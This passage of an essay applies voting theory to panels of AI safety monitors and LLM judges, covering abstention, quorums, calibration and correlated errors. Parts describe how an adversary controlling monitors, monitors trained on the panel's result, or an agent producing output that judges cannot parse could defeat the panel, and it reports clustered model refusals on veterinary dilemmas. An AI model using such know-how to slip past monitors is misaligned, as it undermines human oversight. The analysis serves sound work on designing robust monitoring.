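The same reasoning applies to a small panel. If one monitor is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote of all three is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% when the two weaker monitors abstain. Adding their votes helps only if each is right more than 75% of the time, so being better than chance is not enough.

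However, weak votes become valuable when there are many of them. About 40 independent monitors, each right 60% of the time, are together as accurate as one that is right 90% of the time. In one of McMurray's examples, 2% of the electorate are right 99% of the time and everyone else is right 51% of the time. Everyone votes in equilibrium, although the other 98% would abstain in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model if they knew nothing.

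The threshold depends on how well informed a person is compared with the other voters. If even the best-informed person is right only 51% of the time, the top 56% still vote. McMurray reports support for this in American election surveys, where a person's rank in education predicted turnout better than years of schooling did. He also shows that compulsory voting can make the result less accurate. The ideal method would weight each vote according to its reliability, and voluntary abstention does this crudely by giving the least reliable votes zero weight.

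### Abstaining because of the cost

People also abstain because voting takes time and effort, and this can distort the result. In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Meir and Ghalme (2025) study people who vote if the effort, as a fraction of the value of winning, is below their estimate of the chance that their vote will matter. Suppose that 60% of a population prefer A, the better option, and 40% prefer B. A tenth of the population are B supporters who can vote with no effort. For everyone else, the fraction is spread evenly between zero and one.

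If people believe that one vote hardly matters in a large population, even when the race is close, only the committed 10% vote, and B wins. If people always believe that their vote matters in a close race, turnout can instead settle near 20% of the population for each side. The election is then almost tied, however large the population is. Meir and Ghalme identify a threshold between cases where the more popular option still almost certainly wins and cases where the outcome remains uncertain.

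A system that saves money by running only its cheapest monitors on most actions has the first of these problems. Its decisions reflect what the cheap monitors can detect, even when the full panel would have reached a different verdict.

### Quorum-busting

The voters discussed so far abstained because they wanted the right result or wanted to save effort. Under a participation quorum, which requires a minimum number of votes, whether for or against, opponents of a proposal can also abstain to defeat it. Herrera and Mattozzi call this quorum-busting and analyse it as a contest between two parties.

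In their worked example, a reform party and a status quo party decide how much to spend on bringing out their supporters. Winning is worth 4 to each party. A party that spends x brings out a share 1 − e^(−x) of its supporters. Neither party knows how popular the reform is, and every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The equilibrium depends on the quorum:

| Participation quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
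|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of 25%, the status quo party stops campaigning and hopes for a low turnout. The reform party spends more than before and brings out 62% of its supporters. Those voters alone meet the quorum if at least 41% of the population support the reform, which happens 59% of the time. The quorum therefore lowers turnout and also makes the reform more likely to pass, although quorums are supposed to protect the status quo. The status quo party accepts the lower chance of winning because it loses about 0.4 from it but saves 0.69 in spending.

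If half the population would vote without a quorum, a quorum of 40% reduces expected turnout to 35%, so the vote usually fails. Herrera and Mattozzi conclude that a designer who wants a certain turnout should set the quorum at less than half that level.

From 1997, Oregon required a turnout of at least 50% for local votes on property taxes, and this requirement seems to have decided about one in eight results. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count by Foley (2006) in which 141 of 1,117 measures failed only because turnout was too low. In 80% of these failures, turnout was above 40%. Half of the 141 would have passed if just enough more people had voted "no" to bring turnout to 50%. For example, if 26% of the electorate vote for a measure and 20% against, the measure fails because turnout is only 46%. If another 4% vote against it, turnout reaches 50% and the measure passes by 26 to 24.

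In about 70 cases, then, opponents who stayed at home defeated a measure that their votes against it could have helped to pass. The count doesn't show how many intended this, because a boycott and a lack of interest produce the same figures. The evidence of intent is better in Italy. In 2005, Catholic bishops urged people to abstain from referendums on stem cell research and fertility treatment. Turnout was about 25%, half of what the law required, and the proposals failed although large majorities of those voting supported them, as Maniquet and Morelli recount.

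### Do approval quorums also reward abstention?

Maniquet and Morelli recommend approval quorums, which count only votes for the change, because opponents then can't help the change pass by voting against it. But their main model assumes that voting takes no effort. If voting does take effort, opponents may still stay at home because their votes are unlikely to change the result.

*Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) compares the two quorums when every vote has the same cost. It proves that any equilibrium in which all opponents abstain under one quorum is also an equilibrium under the other. If no opponent votes, every vote cast is for the change, so turnout and approval are equal. In Herrera and Mattozzi's example, once the status quo party had stopped campaigning, the reform party would face the same task under an approval quorum of 25% as under a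 participation quorum.

An approval quorum above half of all voters is the same as a fixed quota, so votes against the change have no effect, and an opponent who finds voting even slightly inconvenient will abstain. Vorobyev and colleagues calculate that a participation quorum usually produces at least as much turnout as an approval quorum of equal size. But they find that an approval quorum of about half the voters, or no quorum, is often best for the voters' overall welfare.

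These results limit Maniquet and Morelli's argument without refuting it. When voting takes effort, opponents have one reason to abstain under an approval quorum, which is to save that effort. Under a participation quorum they have a second reason, because their votes can bring about the result they want to prevent. Maniquet and Morelli briefly discuss the effort of voting and argue that this second reason still makes the participation quorum worse.

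An approval quorum can also make it hard for uninformed voters to bring about the right result. Maniquet and Morelli give an example with a quorum of 20% of the electorate. Partisans of the reform make up 10%, informed independents 5% and uninformed independents 40%. If the reform is good, the first two groups give it only 15%, so it needs votes from the uninformed. But if all of them vote for it, it also passes when it is bad. The solution is for each uninformed voter to support the reform with a probability of 20% and otherwise abstain. The reform then gets 23% of the electorate if it is good and 18% if it is bad. This works in theory, but voters would need to know the size of each group quite accurately.

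### Experiments on quorums

*Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2013) compared the two quorums in a laboratory. 144 students at Heidelberg voted in groups of nine over 48 rounds. In each round, the computer assigned every student to the side of change or the status quo, and members of the winning side earned 600 points. Students stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer then drew a random cost in the same range, and a student paid it and voted if it was no higher than the stated amount.

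Half of the groups played some rounds with a participation quorum of four, and the other half played some with an approval quorum of three. The researchers chose these numbers to make the two rules as similar as possible, and only two of the 55 possible tallies give different results. With three votes for change and none against, the change passes under the approval quorum but fails under the participation quorum. With two votes on each side, the participation quorum leads to a coin toss, while the approval quorum keeps the status quo.

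Average participation was 53.8% without a quorum, 47.0% with the approval quorum and 39.9% with the participation quorum. Opponents of change accounted for the fall. The researchers counted students as boycotting the election if they offered to pay nothing to vote. Among opponents who expected to be in a slight majority, they estimated boycott rates of under 1% without a quorum, 22% with the approval quorum and 61% with the participation quorum. The difference between the two quorums is less certain, because most of the differences between them were no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared average willingness to pay group by group, with eight groups for each quorum.

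Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg ran a second experiment, with 216 students, in *What are the best quorum rules?* (2019). They added a reward of 25 points for voting, to represent people who vote from a sense of duty. With this reward, the participation quorum still increased boycotts, but the approval quorum no longer did. This fits two of the researchers' earlier comparison of referendums in EU countries from 1970 to 2007, which linked participation quorums to turnout up to 14 percentage points lower and found no effect of approval quorums.

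The researchers used the students' choices to calculate how often the status quo would win. With six opponents of change and three supporters, it would win 89% of the time without a quorum and 84% with a participation quorum. With three opponents and six supporters, the figures were 11% and 22%. The participation quorum therefore helped whichever side was in the minority. The approval quorum raised the status quo's chances by about four percentage points in every case.

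The second experiment also tested a rejection quorum, under which four votes against a change defeat it even if five people vote for it. This raised the status quo's chances by between 7 and 18 percentage points without causing a boycott, because opponents could reach the quorum only by voting. A designer can therefore protect the default without rewarding abstention. For an AI agent whose default is to wait, the equivalent rule is that four flags stop an action even if five monitors clear it.

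### Voting against one's own evidence under unanimity

Strategic voters may also vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that a jury that must be unanimous to convict can make more wrongful convictions than one that decides by majority, although many people expect it to make fewer.

The reasoning is the same as in the swing voter's curse. Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Suppose eleven of twelve jurors vote to convict because their private evidence points to guilt. The defendant is then almost certainly guilty, so the twelfth juror should vote to convict even if their own evidence points to innocence. But if every juror reasons like this, a vote to convict reveals little about the evidence. In equilibrium, jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict some of the time.

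The table shows this for juries in which each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time, independently of the others'. Half of the defendants are guilty, and jurors consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Each cell gives the share of innocent defendants convicted, followed by the share of guilty defendants acquitted.

| Jurors | Majority, honest votes | Unanimity, honest votes | Unanimity, strategic votes |
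|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22%, 22% | 3%, 66% | 14%, 50% |
| 6 | 7%, 26% | 0.1%, 88% | 19%, 48% |
| 12 | 4%, 12% | almost 0%, 99% | 21%, 48% |

If jurors vote honestly, a unanimity rule nearly eliminates wrongful convictions but acquits most of the guilty. If they vote strategically, juries of six or twelve convict more of the innocent and acquit more of the guilty under unanimity than under majority rule. The rate of wrongful convictions also rises with jury size, approaching 23% in this example. The rate never falls to zero, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the jury paradox.

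Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The researchers could explain both results by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote for innocence prevents a conviction, so mistakes offset much of the effect of strategic voting.

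The prediction also depends on the procedure. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) considers juries whose members can talk before voting, and juries whose disagreement leads to a mistrial. If an acquittal must be unanimous too, a juror's vote also matters when all the others want to acquit, so the juror can no longer assume that the others believe the defendant guilty. The paper finds general conditions under which honest voting is then an equilibrium and unanimity is better than any other rule. McMurray adds that later theorists found that the original result depends on the assumption that every juror's evidence is equally strong.

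### Monitors with no stake in the outcome

Whether these findings apply to a monitor depends on what determines its verdict. An ordinary classifier returns a verdict on the action in front of it. It has no preference about the panel's decision and no information about the voting rule, so it will not boycott a vote or flag an action against its own evidence. If the system blocks an action only when every monitor flags it, the relevant column is unanimity with honest votes. Such a rule causes few false alarms but many misses.

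The harm done by uninformed votes doesn't depend on motives, so it does apply to classifiers. People partly correct for it by abstaining, but a classifier will do so only if the operator sets its abstention threshold to account for the rest of the panel as well as its own error rates. A monitor that is right 70% of the time improves a panel of similar monitors, but combining two of them with a monitor that is right 90% of the time gives worse verdicts than the better monitor alone. When an operator adds a much better monitor, the existing ones should therefore abstain more often or carry less weight.

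Classifiers also don't compensate when another classifier is biased. The Princeton students noticed that the computer always voted for jar 1, so they voted for the other jar to offset it. If one of nine monitors flags everything, the other eight won't change their votes, so the operator has to remove the faulty monitor or raise a fixed quota by one.

A language model that reads a description of the panel in its instructions might abstain strategically, because it may have learned from human writing how strategic voters reason. An operator can reduce this risk by asking the model only to judge the action, without telling it how the system will combine the verdicts.

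### Monitors trained on the panel's result

If developers instead train several monitors together and reward all of them when the panel's decision is right, each monitor has the same goal as the independent voters in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's models. A monitor's verdict affects the reward only when it changes the decision, so training pushes the monitor towards whatever verdict is best in those cases. The monitors could learn to abstain when a better one is likely to vote, which would be useful. But if the panel blocks an action only when every monitor flags it, they could also learn to flag harmless actions.

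The second habit makes the panel fragile. In the strategic equilibrium for six jurors, each juror votes to convict 76% of innocent defendants, and the unanimity rule limits wrongful convictions. If six monitors learned this behaviour and the operator later lowered the requirement from six flags to four, the system would block 84% of harmless actions, whereas honest monitors with the same evidence would block 7%. Individual verdicts are also of little use to a human reviewer, since a flag may reflect the voting rule more than the action.

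The reward can also recreate the other problems. If a monitor loses reward whenever the panel blocks a harmless action but loses nothing when the panel misses a harmful one, it has the incentives of a partisan voter who favors letting actions through, and it can learn to withhold its vote under a participation quorum. If the reward includes a small penalty for each verdict, to save computing time, the monitor is in the position of Vorobyev and colleagues' voters and will abstain when its vote seems unlikely to matter, even under an approval quorum.

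These predictions come from models of people, and trained monitors may behave differently. Developers can avoid most of the risk by rewarding each monitor for the accuracy of its own verdict and choosing the voting rule separately. They would then have to set the abstention thresholds themselves.

### Manipulated monitors

An adversary who controls a monitor does have a stake in the outcome, so the results on partisans and boycotts apply in full. The laboratory figures probably understate the danger, because some students who could have gained from a boycott voted anyway, and none could arrange one with the others. An adversary can direct all its monitors at once, as Herrera and Mattozzi's status quo party directs its campaign, and it loses nothing by keeping them silent.

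Manipulation also changes whether weaker monitors should abstain. Abstaining leaves the decision to the monitors that still vote, which helps only if they have not been manipulated. In the panel with one monitor that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, an adversary might control the best monitor and always make it vote wrongly. The panel is then never right if the other two abstain, and right 36% of the time if they vote, because both must be right. The weaker monitors should therefore abstain if the probability that the best one is manipulated is below 23%, and vote if it is higher.

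## Experiments on model panels with missing verdicts

Language models on a panel often fail to return a usable verdict, though they may have no reason to withhold one. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects several voting rules. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged each piece of feedback as valid (equivalent to a clear) or invalid (equivalent to a flag). Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

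The judges accepted feedback too readily. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it also accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, less than any other judge.

About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, although the judges' instructions gave them no option to abstain. A judge had to repeat each piece of feedback and its line number along with the verdict, and the software lost the verdict if any part didn't match the expected format. Some judges invented labels such as "partially valid". The researchers reduced the missing share to 3.5% by accepting near matches.

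They used the verdicts to estimate each model's precision, the share of its feedback that is valid. The table shows the largest error in these estimates, in percentage points, among the six models with human labels.

| Method | A missing verdict counts as | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | – | 17.6 |
| Majority: valid if at least 8 of 14 judges vote "valid" | "invalid" | 14.8 (4.8 after repair) |
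| Minority veto: invalid if at least 4 of 14 judges vote "invalid" | "valid" | 2.8 (after repair) |
| Regression with five labelled datasets | neither | 1.2 |

Accepting every piece of feedback without using any judges would have given a maximum error of 13.5 points. The majority vote before repair had a larger maximum error than this.

### Why missing verdicts hurt the majority more than the veto

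A missing verdict counts against the feedback under the majority rule and in its favour under the minority veto. Over 92% of the feedback was valid, so the veto's way of treating missing verdicts was usually right. If all 14 judges would accept a piece of feedback but seven of their verdicts go missing, the majority rule rejects it with seven votes for "valid" and none for "invalid", while the veto accepts it.

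Missing verdicts can also make the veto fail. If exactly four judges flag invalid feedback and the software loses one of those verdicts, the feedback passes. But this can happen only to feedback that some judges have flagged, so it barely changed the estimated precision.

Jain and colleagues also tried a supermajority, which accepts feedback if at least 10 of the 14 judges call it valid. They describe it as conceptually equivalent to the minority veto and attribute its worse results to its default of "invalid". The explanation is right, but the two rules differ even when all 14 judges vote. If ten vote "valid" and four vote "invalid", the supermajority accepts the feedback and the veto rejects it. To match the veto on a full panel, the supermajority would have to require 11 "valid" votes, and missing verdicts would then have hurt its results even more.

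The size of the errors also suggests that the verdicts did not go missing at random. If each of 14 verdicts goes missing independently with probability 9.7%, feedback that every judge would accept falls short of 11 "valid" votes 4% of the time, and short of the eight needed for a majority only about 0.02% of the time. Random gaps should therefore have barely affected the majority rule. Yet recovering about two thirds of the missing verdicts reduced that rule's largest error by ten points, so the gaps were probably concentrated on certain models' feedback. The format could have caused this, because if a model gave its line numbers as ranges, such as "2-3", many judges' verdicts on its feedback could fail to match at once.

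### What the veto still missed

The veto's largest error of 2.8 points looks small partly because false alarms and misses cancel out in an estimate of precision. After repair, the veto accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, it would miss 52 of those and reject 42 valid ones. It would accept 935, close to the true 925, although 94 of its decisions would be wrong. These errors don't cancel out for an operator who has to decide whether to block individual actions, so the important result for that purpose is that the veto missed 69% of invalid feedback.

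Lowering the quota would not solve the problem. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges, so even a rule that rejects feedback on a single flag would accept that portion. Such a rule could also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback, because only 58% of it was accepted by all 14 judges.

Jain and colleagues chose the quota of four by comparing the results with human labels. On data not used to make this choice, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points. An operator would need labelled examples to find a suitable quota for another task. The task did not involve detecting harm, and nobody was trying to deceive the judges. An agent might be able to make flags go missing by producing output that judges find hard to copy, and the veto's default would then favour the agent.

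The regression method treats the judges' bias as something to measure and correct. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts a share t of valid feedback and catches a share u of invalid feedback, the judge will accept a total share of

g · t + (1 − g)(1 − u).

For example, a judge with t = 96% and u = 25% accepts 94.4% of the feedback from a model whose true precision is 92.5%. Someone who knows t and u can calculate the true precision from the acceptance rate. But this judge accepts valid feedback only 21 percentage points more often than invalid feedback, so a one-point error in its acceptance rate becomes an error of almost five points in the estimated precision. The researchers therefore fitted the equation to all 14 judges and all 14 models at once, using the human labels to estimate t and u.

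Without labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made it about as good as the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. However, labelling five models' feedback took about 200 hours and left only one labelled model for each test, so the 1.2 is an average of single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The method estimates how often a model is right but doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, so it can help an operator assess an agent but not decide whether to block an action.

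### Judges that abstain when they are unsure

The verdicts in this experiment were missing by accident. A judge designed to abstain needs a confidence threshold below which it gives no verdict, and its stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot test in which GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, chose among possible legal holdings. When the correct holding was not among the options, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Ignoring answers with a stated confidence below 90% removed many of these errors, but finding a threshold that works requires labelled data.

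Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold with about 500 human-labelled cases in which a judge has to choose the better of two texts. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and a level of certainty, such as 90%. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Start with a threshold close to 1, so that the judge answers only when it is almost certain.
2. Count the errors among the verdicts that pass the threshold, and calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible at the chosen level of certainty.
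3. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before this upper limit exceeds the maximum.

With these settings, 22 verdicts with no errors are enough to justify a threshold, as are 100 verdicts with at most five errors. The limit is well below ten because a judge with a true error rate above 10% could make only six or seven errors in 100 by luck.

To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. If a cheap judge's confidence is too low, the system passes the case to a stronger one, and it abstains if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low. On a set of text summaries, with a target error rate of at most 10%, the system gave verdicts on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its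 confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of the splits.

On a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 90% of human annotators agreed with the majority view when the system gave a verdict, compared with 82% when it abstained. An abstention from this kind of judge is therefore evidence that people would also find the case difficult.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also has a judge compare two texts, but shows it the pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. A judge that prefers whichever text comes first then ends up near 50% and abstains. To choose the threshold, SCOPE adds 1 − α to a running total for each wrong verdict on the labelled cases and subtracts α for each right one, where α is the maximum error rate. It picks the most permissive threshold at which the total is −1 or lower.

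If α is 10%, SCOPE allows nine errors in 100 accepted verdicts, compared with five under Jung and colleagues' rule. SCOPE can allow more because its guarantee is weaker. Its error rate stays within the limit on average over all the labelled sets the operator might have drawn, but an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit. Jung and colleagues' method keeps the probability of this to at most 10%.

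A weak judge may have to abstain on most pairs to reach a low error rate. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was wrong about 27% of the time when it had to judge every pair. SCOPE reduced this to 9.7%, but only by accepting fewer than a quarter of the model's verdicts. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model could keep 54% of its verdicts at a similar error rate.

Other designs try to get a useful answer from an unsure judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web for evidence and abstains only if it is still unsure. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge returns a shortlist of answers that is likely to include the right one, even when it can't justify a single choice.

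### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees in Jung and colleagues' paper and in SCOPE require future cases to resemble the labelled ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this requirement by calibrating on some chatbots' answers and judging those of others, and the system still met its target in more than 90% of runs. An adversary is a more serious problem because it can search for actions on which a monitor is confidently wrong. SCOPE lists strategic behaviour by models among the things that could weaken its guarantee.

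When harm is rare, a monitor can also have a low error rate over all verdicts while missing every harmful action. For example, it could satisfy a 10% limit by confidently clearing every action and never abstaining. To limit misses, the operator has to calibrate on harmful actions separately. Under Jung and colleagues' rule, that would require confident verdicts on at least 22 harmful examples, and all of those verdicts would have to be correct.

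Calibrating each monitor doesn't calibrate the panel. Suppose three monitors vote on every action and each is wrong 10% of the time. If each pair of monitors is wrong together on a different 5% of actions, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, more often than any single monitor.

### Calibrating the panel's combined output

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calibrate the panel's combined output. Three language models discuss a multiple-choice question over four rounds, and each gives a probability for every answer. The system averages these probabilities and keeps every answer above a cutoff, which it sets on labelled questions so that it keeps the correct answer at least 95% of the time. If one answer is left, the system acts on it. If several are left, it passes them to a person, and if none is left, a person reviews the whole question.

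In tests on 4,158 questions from eight subjects, the three models ended up unanimous but wrong on 586. The system would have referred 81.9% of these to a person, whereas a rule that acts on any unanimous answer would have referred none. But the system would also have referred 31.9% of the questions on which the models were unanimous and right. Because there were far more of these, only about 30% of the unanimous answers it referred were wrong. Referring every question on which the highest average probability was below 95% did about as well, catching 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

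The guarantee covers how often the correct answer stays in the set, over all questions and for a round chosen in advance. It doesn't limit the error rate on the questions the system acts on. A system that acts on 6% of questions could be wrong on five out of six of them and still lose the correct answer on only 5% of all questions. In law, the system settled on a single answer for 6.2% of questions, and 90% of those it settled before the final round were right. Both law figures come from stopping at the first round that leaves a single answer, which the guarantee also doesn't cover.

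When a model's answer is unreadable, which happened 0.77% of the time, the system treats it as assigning equal probability to every option. The effect depends on the cutoff for keeping an option in the set. With three models and ten options, one unreadable answer adds 3.3 percentage points to each option's average. In the final round, the cutoff was 2.7% or lower in seven of the eight subjects, including law, so a single unreadable answer would keep all ten options in the set and send the question to a person. In mathematics, the cutoff was 26%, so two confident models could still settle the question automatically.

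*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, limits wrong actions more directly. The operator sets the largest acceptable share of questions on which the system acts and is wrong. After each round, the system finds the 128, 256 or 512 labelled questions whose averaged probabilities were most similar to the current question's, and checks how often the panel was right on them. It lowers that accuracy by one margin for chance and another for differences between those questions and the current one, and acts only if the result is high enough.

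The guarantee holds only if discussions that look similar are about equally reliable and the summary of the discussion leaves out little that matters. With the settings in the experiments and 512 questions, the margin for chance alone is 7.6 percentage points, so the system cannot certify an accuracy above about 92%. That may be enough for routine decisions, but an operator would need far more labelled cases for rare and catastrophic harms.

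### Refusals cluster by model and topic

A calibrated judge abstains when it is unsure, but a model may also refuse to answer because of the subject. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models refused in 4.3% of about 1.35 million trials, and nearly all the refusals concerned two veterinary dilemmas. The table shows how often the models gave a usable answer when asked to rate the options in these two.

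| Model | Usable ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash | 97% and 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% without reasoning, 46% with maximum reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% in three settings, 100% in a fourth |

The Claude Sonnet models mostly refused together, while the smaller Claude Haiku always answered, so knowing the developer isn't enough to predict a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered when Huang gave it a fixed reasoning budget. It also began refusing these dilemmas between two rounds of data collection, although its name hadn't changed. With only two dilemmas, both about the same subject, the study can't show how many other topics produce clusters of refusals. It also counts as refusals 118 trials in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a substantive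 answer but declined to put a number on it.

Unreadable answers were not random either. At its maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often put its answer in bold type with a full stop inside the bold, which the software couldn't read. Its answers were unreadable more often on dilemmas where it lacked a strong view. A formatting error can therefore be a sign of doubt, and an operator who drops such verdicts loses more of the close cases than of the clear ones.

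An overall abstention rate of 4.3% can therefore be misleading. Suppose there are nine monitors and a rule allows an action if at least six clear it. If each monitor abstains independently on 4.3% of actions and otherwise clears harmless ones, the rule holds a harmless action about once in 2,800 cases. But if four of the nine use the same underlying model, and that model refuses every veterinary question, the rule holds every veterinary action, however harmless, and the overall abstention rate would not show this.

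If the operator requires five flags to block an action, the same refusals let harmful actions through. Suppose each monitor that votes has an 80% chance of flagging a harmful action, independently of the others. When all nine vote, the rule blocks the action 98% of the time. When four refuse, the other five must all flag it, which happens only 33% of the time. A relative majority of those five would still block it 94% of the time, but only if their errors are independent. If the five also share a model, the outcome of every veterinary case depends on that one model.

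When refusals cluster, an operator who applies the bound n ≥ 2f + a + 1 must use the worst case for a, the number of honest monitors that abstain, instead of the average. If nine monitors each abstain 4.3% of the time, an average of 0.4 abstain, so the panel could probably withstand four manipulated monitors on most actions. But if four honest monitors refuse the same topic, the panel can withstand only two manipulated monitors on that topic.

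Clustering also weakens the guarantees for judges that abstain by design. If veterinary cases make up 1% of the labelled data, a judge could be wrong on all of them and still meet an overall error limit of 10%. An operator who wants to limit errors on a particular topic needs enough labelled cases on that topic. A provider can change what a model refuses without changing the model's name, so the operator has to repeat the measurements while the system is in use.

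## Experiments on model panels with shared errors or corrupted judges

A panel can also go wrong when every judge returns a verdict. The judges may make the same mistake on the same cases, or one judge's score may be far enough off to distort the combined result.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine language models contains. The models belong to seven families and include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as right if it gave the most common human answer.

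Suppose that the errors of k judges have the same variance and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of φ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average of the k errors then varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent errors. This is the number of effective votes. The mean correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

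Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot answers is better. The last column comes from a simulation in which judges with the same error rates vote independently, with some allowance for harder and easier cases.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent |
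|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a demanding test, because an operator needs labelled cases to know which judge is best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI pairs, so the panel was still 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a judge picked at random.

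All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, practically all of these unanimous answers would have been right. An operator who treats nine flags as independent evidence can therefore be far too confident. For example, if monitors raise false alarms on 10% of harmless actions and miss 10% of harmful ones, each independent flag multiplies the odds of harm by nine. If one action in a thousand is harmful, nine independent flags make harm almost certain, but two raise its probability to only 7.5%.

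Because the judges share errors, five of the nine can abstain for reasons unrelated to the case and still leave the panel with 1.84 effective votes, only slightly fewer than all nine provide. But the panel becomes much less resistant to manipulation. Under the bound for manipulated monitors, a relative majority of nine can withstand four manipulated monitors when none abstain, but only one after five honest abstentions. A panel with many abstentions may therefore be nearly as accurate as before on ordinary cases but much easier to attack.

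Some judges made the panel less accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, raised accuracy by 1.3 points, although it was about as accurate as the average judge. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so it mostly added weight to mistakes the panel was already making. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between judges to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

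At least 80% of the human labellers gave the same answer on only 179 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. But the judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on those 179, so ambiguous pairs don't explain most of the loss.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model judges to check product labels for online shopping, applied Kohli's formula to 21 judge configurations. The configurations had a mean correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge.

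Neither study measured monitors on rare harms. Operators who do this should calculate the correlation between monitors' errors separately for harmful and harmless actions. If one action in a thousand is harmful, nearly all errors will usually be false alarms, so an overall correlation will show almost nothing about whether the monitors miss the same attacks.

### Weighting judges and learning from their agreement

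Giving more weight to the better judges might recover part of the lost accuracy. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy on labelled cases, which raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and changed nothing on the other three tasks. The Dawid–Skene method uses no labels and estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree with one another. It reduced accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% but raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain was the best result from either method, and it closed 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulation of the same panel with independent errors. A third method, which uses the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

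Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, obtained larger gains by treating agreement between judges as evidence. Suppose two monitors each flag half of all harmless actions and half of all harmful ones, so neither verdict is informative alone. They agree on 80% of harmless actions but only 20% of harmful ones. Two flags therefore occur together on 40% of harmless actions and 10% of harmful ones, so seeing both divides the odds of harm by four, whereas a majority vote would count them as two votes for blocking.

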